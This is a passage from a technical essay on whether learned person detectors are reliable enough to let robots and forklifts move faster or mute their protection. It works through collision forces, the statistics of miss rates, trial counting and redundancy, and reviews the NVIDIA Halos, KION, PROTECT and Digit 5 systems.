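| 1.0 m/s | 5 J | 447 N | 500 N |
| 2.0 m/s | 20 J | 894 N | 1,000 N |

Being pinned rather than free to move makes a very large difference for light body parts but only a modest one for the chest, because the trunk is heavy and hardly moves out of the way either way. ISO/TS 15066 gives a hand an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms. At 1 metre per second, a free hand absorbs 0.3 joules, while a hand pinned against the counter absorbs all 5 joules of the robot's kinetic energy.

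The clamped column covers only the impact. A motor that keeps pushing adds force for as long as it runs, and that force depends little on speed. Slow mode protects a clamped person only if the arm also detects the resistance and stops pushing. Even then, ordinary brakes hold the arm where it stopped, so the person stays pinned until the arm backs off or someone moves it. A sofa cushion softens the impact more than a floor would, but the arm can press the sleeper down into the cushion.

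### Whose bodies the limits describe

The force and pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 are based on data from adults. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adult volunteers and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The bibliography of ISO/TS 15066 lists their final report, from December 2014, and a 1988 US Army report on the body masses of male military aviators. ISO expected the limits to change in later editions.

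The limits therefore mark the point at which adults begin to feel pain, which leaves a margin before injury. Nobody has shown that children have the same margin. A child's ribs are more flexible than an adult's, a baby's skull has not yet fused, and a child's head makes up a larger share of the body. Researchers cannot ethically settle the question by applying pressure to young children until they feel pain.

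The adult limits fit small children poorly because they are high relative to a child's weight. The 140 newtons allowed on an adult's chest equal about a fifth of the weight of a 75-kilogram person, nearly the whole weight of a 15-kilogram child, and 3.6 times the weight of the 4-kilogram newborn in Euro NCAP's tests. If a 10-kilogram arm lost power and came to rest on a baby of that weight, it would press with up to 98 newtons, which is within the adult limit but could stop the baby from breathing.

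A child is also easier to knock over. If the arm hit a person at 1 metre per second and the two then moved together, a 75-kilogram adult would move at about 0.12 metres per second and a 15-kilogram child at 0.4. The motors could push either of them faster. A child who falls may be hurt more by the floor or the edge of the counter than by the arm.

Most of what we know about how much force children tolerate comes from car crashes. The US crash protection standard FMVSS 208 allows a crash dummy's chest to compress by up to 63 millimetres for an average adult man, 40 for a six-year-old and 34 for a three-year-old. In the clamping example, which assumes adult stiffness, the chest compresses by 20 millimetres at 1 metre per second and 40 at 2 metres per second. A softer chest would compress further. The comparison is rough, because a seat belt and a robot's gripper load the chest differently.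 But the crash limits concern severe injury, not pain, so an arm that compresses a chest by nearly that much is moving far too fast for a house with children.

### No chance to step aside

Designers usually count on people to avoid some of the harm themselves. ISO 13849-1 includes a chart for choosing a performance level (PL) based on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. For a serious injury with rare exposure, the chart gives PL c if people can avoid the harm and PL d if they hardly can. With frequent exposure, those levels rise to PL d and PL e.

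An alert adult whom the model misses can often still hear the motors, see the arm coming and step back. If nine out of ten alert adults in the arm's path get out of the way, ten misses lead to one collision. Ten misses of sleeping people lead to ten collisions. If the model also misses sleepers five times as often as alert adults, as Faster RCNN did with children, a sleeper in the arm's path is fifty times as likely to be hit as an alert adult.

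These figures are invented, but the two effects multiply whatever the real figures are, because the model is worst at detecting the people who are least able to get out of the way. A baby in a bouncer can't step aside either, and a toddler may not understand that it should. The lights and warning sounds that factories use to alert workers do little for any of them. A loud warning might wake the person on the sofa, but people startled awake tend to sit up, which would bring their head towards the robot's arm.

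## How rare a missed person must be, and how that could be shown

A missed person is hurt only if the arm reaches them, they fail to get out of the way, and the contact is hard enough to injure. A designer can estimate the risk by multiplying the chances of these events, including the miss itself. IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2024), a technical report on setting reliability targets for safety functions, covers much the same quantities: how often people are exposed, how likely the hazardous event is, whether people can avoid harm, how often the safety function has to act, and how much risk is tolerable.

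For the kitchen robot, the calculation is:

injuries per hour = D × m × h × a × s

- D is how many times per hour the software queries the model while someone is in the room.
- m is the probability that the model misses that person.
- h is the probability that the arm's path then meets the person.
- a is the probability that the person doesn't get out of the way.
- s is the probability that the contact injures them.

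Suppose the software queries the model only before switching to fast mode, and D is 1. If m is one in a thousand, h is 0.1, a is 0.5 and s is 0.2, the result is one injury in 100,000 hours. That is more than eleven years for one robot running around the clock, but 1,000 such robots would injure about 88 people a year.

Each probability has to describe the people who remain after the previous step, and using averages over everyone instead can give a badly wrong result. Suppose 90% of the people in the room are alert adults. The model misses 0.1% of them, and 10% of those in the arm's path fail to get away. The other 10% are asleep. The model misses 1% of them, and none get away. On average, the model misses 0.19% of people, and 19% can't avoid the arm. Multiplying these averages gives 36 collisions for every 100,000 people in the arm's path. Calculating the two groups separately and adding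 the results gives 109, three times as many.

D also needs evidence. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) splits a car's risk into how often obstacles appear and how often the software misclassifies them, and works out how much data each figure requires. Someone would similarly have to measure how often people are in real kitchens when a robot is due to speed up.

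### From a ceiling to a miss rate

PL d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. If a designer uses this as the ceiling for missed people, the highest acceptable miss rate is the ceiling divided by D. With one occupied query an hour, the model can be allowed to miss at most one person in a million. The designer can't use a and s to relax this figure, because the ISO 13849-1 chart for choosing a performance level already accounts for avoidance and severity.

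The target depends heavily on how the building is used. In a warehouse where someone is present for only one query a week, a miss rate of about one in 6,000 would meet the same ceiling, provided the designer hasn't already used the low exposure to justify a lower performance level.

Applying the ceiling to missed people is questionable, however, because it limits the rate of hardware failures, not how often a working sensor misses someone. In the draft of its new sensor standard, the IEC warns that the general functional safety standards give too little guidance on preventing detection failures.

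The draft's minimum decision probabilities would be a better starting point. The draft also limits how often environmental interference may cause a loss of detection. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) applied the earlier 2019 specification to learned models. They derived the required probability of a correct decision from the permitted rate of dangerous failures and how often the system must respond. For safety integrity level 3, the counterpart of PL e, they allowed 2.5 wrong decisions in 100 million, so a target designed for detection is not necessarily easier to meet.

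A designer could also start from a tolerable rate of harm and work backwards to a miss rate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for a system that recognizes a particular sign, using a safety analysis of the whole system to set a limit of two missed signs in 10,000 operations. If the kitchen robot's makers tolerated one injury in ten million hours, the miss rate could be at most one in 100,000 under the example's figures. They would have to defend both the tolerable injury rate and their estimates of h, a and s.

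### How many trials without a miss

Suppose a model's true miss rate is one in a million. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a miss, each with a person in the room, is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. At three million trials, this chance falls to 5%. If a model completes that many without a miss, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below one in a million. For any miss rate p, the number of trials is:

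n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Patel and Jung (2026) call the approximation the rule of three in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* and apply it to object detectors for cars. The table gives the number of trials needed for several miss rates, and how often a robot would miss someone at each rate if the room was occupied for one query an hour.

| Miss rate | Clean trials needed | One missed person every |
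|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 299 | 4 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6 weeks |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 14 months |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | about 3 million | 114 years |

A thousand trials without a missed person show only that the miss rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, the robot could still miss someone every two weeks.

Only trials with a person present count towards these totals. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) illustrates this with stop signs, where a test for missed signs needs only images that contain one. In its example, a model must miss no more than 148 signs in 100,000 images to show with 99.99% confidence that its miss rate is at most 0.2%. A test can allow some misses if it includes more trials. With a single miss, the kitchen robot's makers would need about 4.7 million trials to show a rate below one in a million.

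A good model can also fail the zero-miss test. One that misses only one person in ten million has about a 26% chance of at least one miss in three million trials. The makers need a model much better than the target to be reasonably sure of passing.

If each robot queried the model once an hour with someone in the room, three million trials would take one robot 342 years, or 1,000 robots 125 days. The robots could collect these trials in shadow mode, in which the software records the model's answers without acting on them and the arm stays slow. A company with a large fleet could manage this, but it would also need to know who was actually in each room. A person checking the recorded images would also miss a child hidden from the camera behind the counter, so the homes would need extra cameras or reliable records of who was where.

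A developer can also pass the test by making the model report a person more readily. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) points out that developers may have tuned their systems for this purpose. The developer should fix the threshold before the test and report the false alarms along with the misses.

### Why a mostly empty room flatters the model

Suppose someone is in the kitchen for 5% of queries. The model misses 1% of these people and correctly recognizes 95% of empty rooms. Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone is present when the model answers "empty":

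(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.00055

The model misses one person in a hundred, but only about one "empty" answer in 1,800 is wrong, mainly because the room is usually empty. If someone were present for half the queries, about one "empty" answer in 96 from the same model would be wrong.

Overall accuracy is even less informative. This model answers 95.2% of queries correctly. If it missed 10% of people instead of 1%, it would put ten times as many people in danger, but its accuracy would fall only to 94.75%. A model that always answered "empty" would be 95% accurate.

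The one-in-1,800 figure is still useful for deciding how far to trust a particular answer in a particular house, but a buyer can't apply it to a busier one. The miss rate depends on who is in the room and what they are doing, but not on how often the room is empty.

### What counts as one trial

A camera that takes two images a second records 7,200 images of someone asleep on the sofa for an hour. Together they amount to roughly one trial, because a model that misses the sleeper in one image will probably miss them in the rest. Counting each image as a separate trial would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

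Patel and Jung tested detectors that find cars in lidar data to see whether the share of wrong detections stayed below a set limit under new conditions. Of 240 comparisons, 168 gave a definite answer when they counted every frame as an independent trial, but only 5 did when they counted each continuous recording as one trial. One of their two data sets had 6,019 frames but only 150 recordings, each about 20 seconds long. Showing even a 1% limit needs at least 299 trials. Their limit concerned false detections, not missed cars, but the same counting problem applies to missed people.

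Assuming that frames are independent can also make a poor detector look good. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues tested a detector on deliberately difficult images, including people hidden behind boxes and people with their bodies fully covered. It missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or about 25%. They calculated that if the system failed only when the detector missed someone in nine consecutive frames, the probability of failure would be 0.25⁹, or about four in a million. This is below the PL b limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. They note that the calculation holds only if the frames are independent and the detector has no systematic weaknesses. They had already found some weaknesses, such as missing a person who bends down to tie a shoe.

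The comparison also mixes units, because the result is a probability for each group of nine frames and the limit is a rate per hour. At two images a second, an hour contains 800 groups. If someone were always in the room, the model would miss them in all nine frames of a group about once every 300 hours, even if the frames were independent. Waiting for nine images could also take 4.5 seconds, which would raise the kitchen robot's protective separation distance to almost 13 metres.

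#### Rare cases

A few unusual situations can account for nearly all the misses. Suppose 98% of the people in the kitchen are standing adults, and the model misses one in 10,000 of them. The other 2% are asleep under blankets, and the model misses 10% of them. The overall miss rate is 0.21%, and 95% of the people missed are sleepers. A test with 3,000 people in these proportions would include only 60 sleepers. Even if the model found all 60, its miss rate for sleepers could still be almost 5%.

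It makes more sense to test each situation separately and combine the results according to how often each one occurs. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) presents a method for this. In its simplest example, rain or no rain, low or high wind, and day or night combine into eight situations, each with its own estimate of how reliably a component works. More data makes an estimate less uncertain, and a situation with no data keeps its full uncertainty instead of being given the average. Applied to a YOLOv12 detector trained on road images, the method revealed situations where the detector was weak and gaps in the data, which a single failure rate had hidden.

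For a kitchen, the categories might be posture, covering, age, lighting and how much of the body is visible. The number of combinations grows quickly with each category, and nobody can be sure the list includes every situation that matters. But if the makers record more sleeping people and children than an average home contains, they can at least learn about the cases most likely to cause harm.

Evidence from one situation may not carry over to another. Patel and Jung chose a cut-off for uncertain detections in clear weather and then used it in rain. Among the detections it accepted, the average share that were wrong rose from 9% to 17%. A common measure of how well the uncertainty scores separated right from wrong detections improved slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, so a designer who checked only that measure would have missed the problem.

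#### Simulation

Simulation can supply rare cases without putting anyone at risk. A developer can place a virtual toddler in every part of a kitchen, vary the lighting, cover the child with different blankets, and see where the model fails. The simulator records the toddler's position, so each scene is labelled correctly even when furniture hides the child.

A million simulated images aren't necessarily a million independent trials, though, especially if they use the same ten bodies and five blankets. The resulting miss rate also applies to the simulated homes, not real ones. A binding annex in the IEC's draft covers the use of such models for simulated tests and how to verify them. For the kitchen robot, simulation would be most useful for finding weaknesses that the makers then check with real people and realistic dummies.

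#### Updates

Retraining a model may improve its detection of people under blankets but worsen its detection of people in wheelchairs. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that the whole system needs validating again after any retraining, because engineers can't trace the effects of a change in detail. After retraining, the three million trials no longer apply to the model in the robot. A new prompt, threshold or compressed version can also invalidate them.

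The makers can run the new model on the old recordings, which is much faster than collecting new ones. But if they used the old model's misses to improve the new one, those recordings are no longer an independent test. They then need new trials, at least for the situations they tried to improve. If the model runs on another company's servers, they also need a guarantee that the company won't replace the model without notice.

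### When two channels miss the same person

Using two detectors seems to avoid the need for such an enormous test. The robot would slow down whenever either one reported a person. If each detector misses one person in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person only once in a million. Each detector would need only about 3,700 trials without a miss to support its one-in-a-thousand rate.

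But if the second detector also misses 10% of the people that the first one misses, both miss one person in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula for two detectors with the same small miss rate p:

probability that both miss ≈ ρp + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With p at one in a thousand, the results are:

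| Correlation | Both miss the same person |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,660 |

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations between pairs of small neural networks that classified handwritten letters or simple photographs. Training both networks on the same images gave a correlation between 0.71 and 0.74. Training them on separate images lowered it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Using a different architecture made almost no difference. These are simple tasks, and the correlation for modern person detectors may be different. But two models from different companies could easily share a weakness if both were trained mainly on pictures of upright adults.

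The errors coincided most often when the networks were confident. On the eighth of the letter images that the networks answered most confidently, the correlation between their errors was about 1, so when one network was wrong, the other nearly always was too. A designer therefore can't assume that two confident answers are much safer than one.

Proving that the correlation is low enough also takes a lot of data. Using the method of Gottschalk and colleagues, the makers would need about 2.7 million trials to show that two detectors are independent enough for a combined miss rate of one in a million. That is almost as many as they would need to test the whole system directly.

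Different types of sensor should share fewer errors, but they can still miss the same person. Kurzidem and colleagues added conventional motion detection to catch people in unusual poses that the learned detector missed. This could help detect someone tying a shoe, but a sleeping person hardly moves, so both detectors could miss them.

#### The Augsburg trial

*KoARob* describes a redundant system that Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif built at the University of Augsburg. A KUKA arm lifted returned parcels onto a table, where a worker opened and sorted them. Five stereo cameras recorded the worker, and three learned models with different designs located the worker's joints. The robot stopped if the worker came too close, and the minimum distance was larger for the head than for the hands. It also stopped if part of the software no longer sent new position data.

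Bermuth and colleagues labelled 1,100 images of 10 people to evaluate the three models. Two models used only colour images and failed to locate 0.4% and 0.7% of the people to within half a metre. The third also used depth images and located everyone, though less precisely. When the team merged the three outputs, every joint was within 30 centimetres of a detected position.

They describe this as 100% reliability over a short trial. If all 1,100 images were independent, the result would show a miss rate below 0.27%. But the team recorded them at ten images a second in bursts of a few seconds, so they contain far fewer independent trials. If each person counted as one trial, ten successes would show only that the miss rate is below 26%. The limit that the trial supports is somewhere between these two figures, and even the lower one is far too high to support a miss rate of one in a million.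 All the images also came from the same workplace, where the designers could control the lighting, camera positions and clothing, which a home robot's makers can't do.

Bermuth and colleagues rate their system as Category B, the simplest design in ISO 13849-1, even though it uses three models. The software merges the models into one channel, the distance check has no backup, and automatic tests would find fewer than 60% of dangerous faults. They estimate that the system would need at least three years of demonstrated reliable operation to qualify for a performance level. Three years is about 26,000 hours, much less than a million.

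### What false alarms cost

Adding detectors makes false alarms more frequent. If each of three detectors reports a person in 5% of empty rooms, and these errors are independent, at least one will report a person in 14% of them. Bermuth and colleagues also tried stopping the robot whenever their three models disagreed, which happened in 21% of the images.

This may be an acceptable tradeoff for a household robot. The table assumes that the kitchen is empty 95% of the time and that the arm moves at 1 metre per second when the model recognizes that it is empty, and at 0.25 metres per second otherwise.

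| Empty rooms recognized | Average speed | Compared with slow mode |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 0.93 m/s | 3.7 times |
| 80% | 0.82 m/s | 3.3 times |
| 50% | 0.61 m/s | 2.4 times |
| 30% | 0.46 m/s | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 0.32 m/s | 1.3 times |

Even if the model failed to recognize half of the empty rooms, the arm would be more than twice as fast as in slow mode, so the designer can use a very cautious threshold. Strict limits may require such a threshold, because in Patel and Jung's tests the cut-offs that met a 1% limit after conditions changed kept at most 29% of the correct detections.

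The gain is smaller when the robot spends much of its time gripping, waiting or planning. The best result in Bricher and Müller's factory experiment was a 15% shorter cycle. If false alarms kept the arm slow for a fifth of the time, the saving would shrink to about 12%. The makers would then have to decide whether that saving justified a test with millions of trials.

False alarms also tend to cluster. Bermuth and colleagues expected their robot to stand still for as long as the worker stayed in an area with poor visibility. In a kitchen, a coat over a chair could keep the arm slow until someone moves the coat.

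## Systems that already relax protection on a learned finding of absence

Several companies and research groups have built systems that let a machine move faster, or switch off part of its protection, when software finds no person nearby. These systems are for factories and warehouses, where unnecessary stops cost money and the people are trained adults.

### The 2021 proposal

Himmelsbach and colleagues put the idea into the distance formula itself. They multiplied Sh, the distance a person can cover before the robot stops, by a new variable T:

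Sp = (Sh × T) + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

T is 1 if the approaching object is a person and 0 if it is a machine, such as a driverless cart that carries parts (an automated guided vehicle, or AGV). When T is 0, the formula leaves out the object's own movement. For an arm moving at 2.5 metres per second, the estimated protective separation distance then falls from 3.5 to 1.5 metres, so a cart could pass 2 metres closer without slowing the arm.

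Their software did not use a learned model. It set T to 1 if the highest temperature in a 32 by 32 pixel thermal image exceeded 24 °C. Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that a cart with a hot motor would only slow the robot unnecessarily. Missing a person is dangerous, because the formula drops the allowance for walking if the person's reading stays below the limit, even as they walk towards the arm. From about 2.5 metres away, the wide-angle sensor, one of the team's two, gave much the same reading for a person as for an empty scene.

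They also suggested that T could be the probability that the object is a person. If T were 0.3, the formula would include 30% of the walking distance, which is too little for a person and more than necessary for a cart. It would be safer to set T to 1 whenever the probability exceeds a very low limit.

### Muting a forklift inside a trailer

The chip maker NVIDIA has published a much more detailed design, the Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint, with software and documentation that other companies can adapt. "Outside-in" means that cameras fixed to the building supplement the sensors on the robot. The main example is an autonomous forklift that loads truck trailers. Its sensors falsely register cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, so it crawls or stops. The blueprint's software therefore mutes the forklift's onboard safety system while the forklift is in the trailer and the software detects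 no workers in the loading area. If a worker enters, the software turns the onboard system back on.

The process starts with an object detector called RT-DETR, which NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list as part of the main source of safety information. It finds people and forklifts in the camera images, and other software tracks them from one image to the next. The installer marks zones and lines, which NVIDIA calls tripwires, in the area the cameras cover. NVIDIA's *Getting Started* says the software reports an event when someone enters a zone or crosses a tripwire. The tripwire at the trailer entrance exists only in software, so unlike a light beam, it can't register a person the detector has missed.

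A separate program checks the cameras. According to NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)*, the installer first has it record each camera's normal picture, including its brightness, contrast, sharpness, detail and colour. During operation it compares live images with that record. It reports a camera as invalid if something blocks the lens, the picture fogs up or loses focus, or the video stream fails. At startup it treats every camera as invalid until a run of images has passed the checks. This gives the cameras some of the self-checking that a safety scanner has.

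The program ignores brief glitches by reporting a change only if it lasts. A worker can cross the tripwire in less than a second, so a glitch at that moment might hide the crossing without causing the program to report the camera as invalid.

The next component combines reports from several cameras that cover the same area. It discards reports that arrive too late and, according to NVIDIA's *Safety Event Integrator (SEI)*, passes on the most severe events first.

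Finally, a state machine, a program that moves between a few defined states according to fixed rules, chooses whether to mute the forklift's safety system. It can run on what NVIDIA calls a safety island, a part of the chip with its own power supply, clock and connections. NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* gives the rule. The software mutes the forklift's safety system only if all three of these conditions hold:

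- The forklift is inside the trailer.
- The count of people in the trailer is zero.
- No person is in the restricted area near the trailer entrance.

If any condition fails, the software sends the command to unmute. It does the same after certain faults, such as a lost connection or a lack of fresh data, and then keeps the forklift's protection active until an external controller requests a release.

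### How the software can miss a worker

Suppose a worker wheels a tall stack of boxes into the trailer and kneels at the far end to secure the load. As the worker crosses, the boxes hide most of their body from every camera, and the detector finds no person.

The count of people therefore stays at zero. NVIDIA's rule adds one when the software registers someone entering the trailer and subtracts one when it registers someone leaving, so the count may not match the number of people inside.

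The camera monitor raises no alarm, because the image is sharp, well lit and unobstructed, and one more person doesn't make the scene unusual. Even a perfect monitor of this kind would flag only images that the detector might handle badly, so it would miss an ordinary image in which the detector overlooked someone.

Combining the views doesn't help if no camera has produced a report. If one camera catches the worker's shoulder, the detector may give it a low score. NVIDIA says this stage forwards only events that meet a high confidence threshold, so the worker's entry might never be counted. Companies that adapt the blueprint can change this stage, and a cautious designer would set a much lower threshold for a person entering than for one leaving.

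The state machine's inputs are then a forklift in the trailer, a count of zero and a clear restricted area, so it mutes the forklift's safety system. The safety island makes the processor more likely to apply the rule correctly, but the rule gives the wrong result if the count is wrong.

The forklift now drives towards a worker kneeling between the cargo and the trailer wall with little room to step aside. Its own sensors might well have stopped it, since they were already stopping it for walls and boxes.

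The count can also go wrong even when the detector works. If two workers walk in side by side and the tracking software registers one crossing, the count returns to zero when one of them leaves, while the other is still inside. Discarding late reports can also make the count wrong. A report of where someone was standing five seconds ago is of little use, but if the software discards an equally late report that someone entered, the count stays too low until something corrects it.

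Missed detections affect the restricted area less than the count, because the software keeps checking the area. If the detector misses a worker there in one image, it may find them in the next. The count depends on the few images that show the crossing.

### When part of the system fails

A safety scanner signals "occupied" when it finds a fault in itself. NVIDIA's design follows the same principle in many cases, but not all.

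According to NVIDIA's announcement, the system falls back to the forklift's own safety functions when a camera degrades. The *Integration Guide* describes a narrower response, in which the sample software discards reports from a camera that the monitor has declared invalid. The faults that lock the software into its safe state include the failure of all sensors but not of a single sensor. If one of three cameras fogs up, the other two may cover the gap. But if only the fogged camera had a clear view of part of the entrance, a worker could cross there unnoticed, so installers should test for this case.

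The latest version, 1.3, includes a preview of another monitor, which checks whether the detection software is running properly. When it finds a problem, the sample software records incoming events but doesn't act on them. NVIDIA warns that this suppresses decisions instead of commanding a safe state, and that developers must not use the monitor to trigger a safe state. If the forklift's sensors were already muted, a report of a worker entering might not reactivate them unless another check, such as the limit on data age, caught the problem first.

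When the faults have cleared and a controller requests a release, the sample software resets its internal state. If that sets the count to zero, the software no longer counts a worker who stayed in the trailer during the fault, and it could mute the forklift on its next trip inside. Someone would have to look into the trailer before the controller requests a release, as an operator checks a fenced cell before pressing its reset button. NVIDIA's sample receiver, which stands in for the forklift during tests, automatically sends one release request when it first makes contact. A real forklift shouldn't do this without an equivalent check.

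### What TÜV Rheinland inspected

NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* describes the trailer-loading example as a "safety concept, inspected by TÜV Rheinland", a German testing organization. A safety concept sets out how a design should keep people safe. Inspecting one can reveal a missing fault check or an unsuitable architecture, but it doesn't show how often an installed system will miss a worker.

The finished system still needs certification. NVIDIA runs an accredited inspection lab that checks whether a customer has integrated the Halos components correctly. The customer then takes the lab's certificate to an independent certification agency, which assesses the complete system. NVIDIA says its operating system, which the detector runs on, is certified to automotive safety standards, but that certificate does not cover the detector's miss rate.

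The blueprint is in early access, and NVIDIA says some features are still in alpha and unsuitable for production. The blueprint includes a tool, also in preview, that compares the system's decisions with the true positions of people in a simulated warehouse. A developer could use it to find situations where the system misses workers.

NVIDIA has validated the trailer example for only one forklift. If two enter the area together, the software may not reliably match commands to the right forklift, according to NVIDIA's *Known Limitations*. A command to mute could then reach the forklift near a worker instead of the one in the empty trailer.

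### KION's trial

KION, a forklift manufacturer, is developing its own version for automated truck loading (KION, 2026). Fixed cameras send images to an on-site NVIDIA computer, where NVIDIA's Halos Foundation Model, trained partly on KION's data, locates people and industrial trucks. KION demonstrated this use at the CeMAT trade fair in Shanghai in October 2025. In March 2026 it said that a proof of concept in a live warehouse would follow later that year, but it gave no miss rate or estimate of time saved.

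In a separate pilot, KION already had an autonomous forklift working in a live warehouse in Épinoy, France, where more than 200 manually driven trucks operate. The forklift uses cameras on the ceiling and on the vehicle to find pallets and carry them to their destinations. The pilot shows that KION can automate transport among human drivers, but not that a judgment that no one is present is reliable enough to mute a forklift's safety system.

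### PROTECT

Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype that two institutes of Fraunhofer, a German research organization, developed for robot arms. It divides the area around the arm into three zones. The arm runs at full speed when the software detects a person in the first zone, slows down when it detects one in the second, and stops when it detects one in the third. An automated guided vehicle in any zone doesn't change the arm's speed, because the designers see no risk of a collision with it.

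Kurzidem and colleagues describe the detection system in the project's white paper. Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth from different angles, so a person hidden from one camera may be visible to another. The system uses publicly available detectors to find people and AGVs, and adds a second layer of conventional motion detection, which doesn't use a learned model.

The team also specified that the system must work around trained workers, who may carry things such as toolboxes. They assumed the usual walking and reaching speeds of 1.6 and 2 metres per second, which do not cover a running child.

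On the team's deliberately difficult test images, the detector missed about a quarter of the people. Kurzidem and colleagues sorted the dangerous situations into three groups, each with its own remedies:

| Why the detector misses people | Example | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Something hides part of the body | A worker carrying a large box | More cameras, or models that look for separate body parts |
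| The posture is unusual | A worker crouching or lying on the floor | Motion detection, models that locate joints, or more varied training images |
| The clothing is unusual | A worker in a fire protection suit | More varied training images |

For their first version, they chose extra cameras to cover hidden people and motion detection to cover people in unusual postures. They planned to examine further remedies in the next phase, so the white paper doesn't report how many of the missed people these layers would catch together.

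Motion detection makes it hard to ignore AGVs, because a moving cart triggers it as readily as a moving worker. To keep the arm at full speed, the software presumably has to disregard movement that the detector attributes to an AGV. It could then also disregard a worker whom the detector has mistaken for an AGV, or one walking close beside a real one. Motion detection would be a fully independent second layer only if any movement slowed the arm, but then the system would lose its advantage over a scanner.

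#### What still prevents deployment

Kurzidem and colleagues see technical and legal obstacles. Machinery standards hold a learned model to the same requirements as conventional software but give little guidance on how to meet them. The team therefore adopted a car-industry development process in which engineers repeatedly test the model, look for weaknesses and correct them.

They also found it hard to turn a requirement for the whole system into one for the model. Their top-level requirement was that a forceful collision between the arm and a worker should be improbable. They derived a limit on missed people from this, but they consider it impossible to set definite performance requirements for the model at the start. Engineers use learned models because nobody can write an exact specification of what a person looks like, and the lack of one also makes the model difficult to verify.

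They think test results alone can't fill the gap, because there are too few samples and the model's inner workings are hard to interpret. They also want evidence about properties such as robustness to image noise. Much of the work is still manual, including searching images for patterns in the model's errors.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Net* presents the camera system, for now, as an assistance system that supplements conventional protection such as light barriers. This makes it less dangerous for the camera system to miss a person, but it also limits the benefit. If an AGV crosses a light barrier that stops the arm, the arm stops even when the camera software has correctly identified the AGV. To keep the arm moving, a designer would have to mute the barrier or move it closer to the arm, and people's safety would then depend partly on the camera system.

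### Digit 5

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid robot for warehouses and factories. Earlier versions had to work behind physical barriers. In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Digit 5 uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, and it stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. It also gives visual and audible warnings before it moves.

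Here the software adds protection when it detects a person, whereas in the trailer it removes protection when it finds nobody. But Digit's normal motion also depends on the software not missing anyone. If the software fails to detect a person in Digit's path, nothing triggers the stop, and the robot keeps moving as it would in an empty aisle. The lack of a detection therefore has the same effect as an output of "no one is here", even if the software never produces that output.

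The trailer system, however, switches off sensors that might have detected the missed worker. Going by its published description, Digit's detection system doesn't switch anything off, so any other protection the robot has stays active.

A robot that balances on two legs may fall if it cuts power to its motors. It can avoid falling by sitting down first, but a designer has to count the time this takes as part of the stopping time in the distance formula.

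NVIDIA has published sample software that controls Digit with external cameras, which are separate from Digit 5's onboard detection. The robot works normally if the nearest person is more than 2 metres away, slows down between 1 and 2 metres, and stops below 1 metre. A person approaching at 1.6 metres per second covers the last metre in about 0.6 seconds, so the cameras, software, network and robot would together have to respond within that time. They would have less time if the robot were also moving towards the person.

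If the software misses someone, it may report no violation, and the robot then receives the command for normal operation. Or it may send no command, in which case the sample receiver keeps the last one. This helps if the last command was to stop, because the robot stays still. But if the last command was for normal operation, a brief gap in the data doesn't change the robot's speed.

The system checks for longer failures by exchanging a signal every two seconds. By default, it detects a broken connection after ten missed signals, which takes about 20 seconds, long enough for someone to walk 32 metres. A separate limit on the age of the data may trigger sooner, and a designer would need to set it well below 20 seconds.

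Agility says it has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites. Earlier Digits had to stay behind barriers, so most of those hours probably provide little evidence of how often Digit 5 would miss someone standing next to it. The company is building its own human detection system on NVIDIA's safety hardware and operating software, and NVIDIA says its lab is inspecting that system before another body gives final certification.

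### Detectors, not vision-language models

None of these companies and institutes has described a system in which a VLM decides whether to relax protection. NVIDIA's blueprint uses software called "video search and summarization", which can work with a VLM. But the setup instructions in NVIDIA's guide switch off both the VLM and the language model, leaving a detector, tracking software and fixed rules.

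PROTECT also uses ordinary object detectors. KION uses a foundation model, which is a general model that others can adapt to their own tasks, but doesn't say whether it is a VLM or a narrower detector. The published description of Digit 5 mentions "artificial intelligence algorithms" without naming the type of model.

A detector suits these tasks because it gives positions, and the software has to check many times a minute whether a worker has crossed a line or is less than a metre from the robot. A VLM could perhaps answer questions that the detector can't, such as whether a heap of protective clothing might have someone in it. In the safest arrangement, its answer could keep the forklift's sensors active but never mute them.

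### How much time the robots save

The companies that sell the equipment make the strongest claims about productivity. NVIDIA's *Robot Safety* promises higher speeds when zones are clear, fewer false stops and more throughput, but gives no measured gains. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, instead cites floor space, saying a customer can't put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a plexiglass enclosure measuring 10 by 20. If he meant feet, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres.

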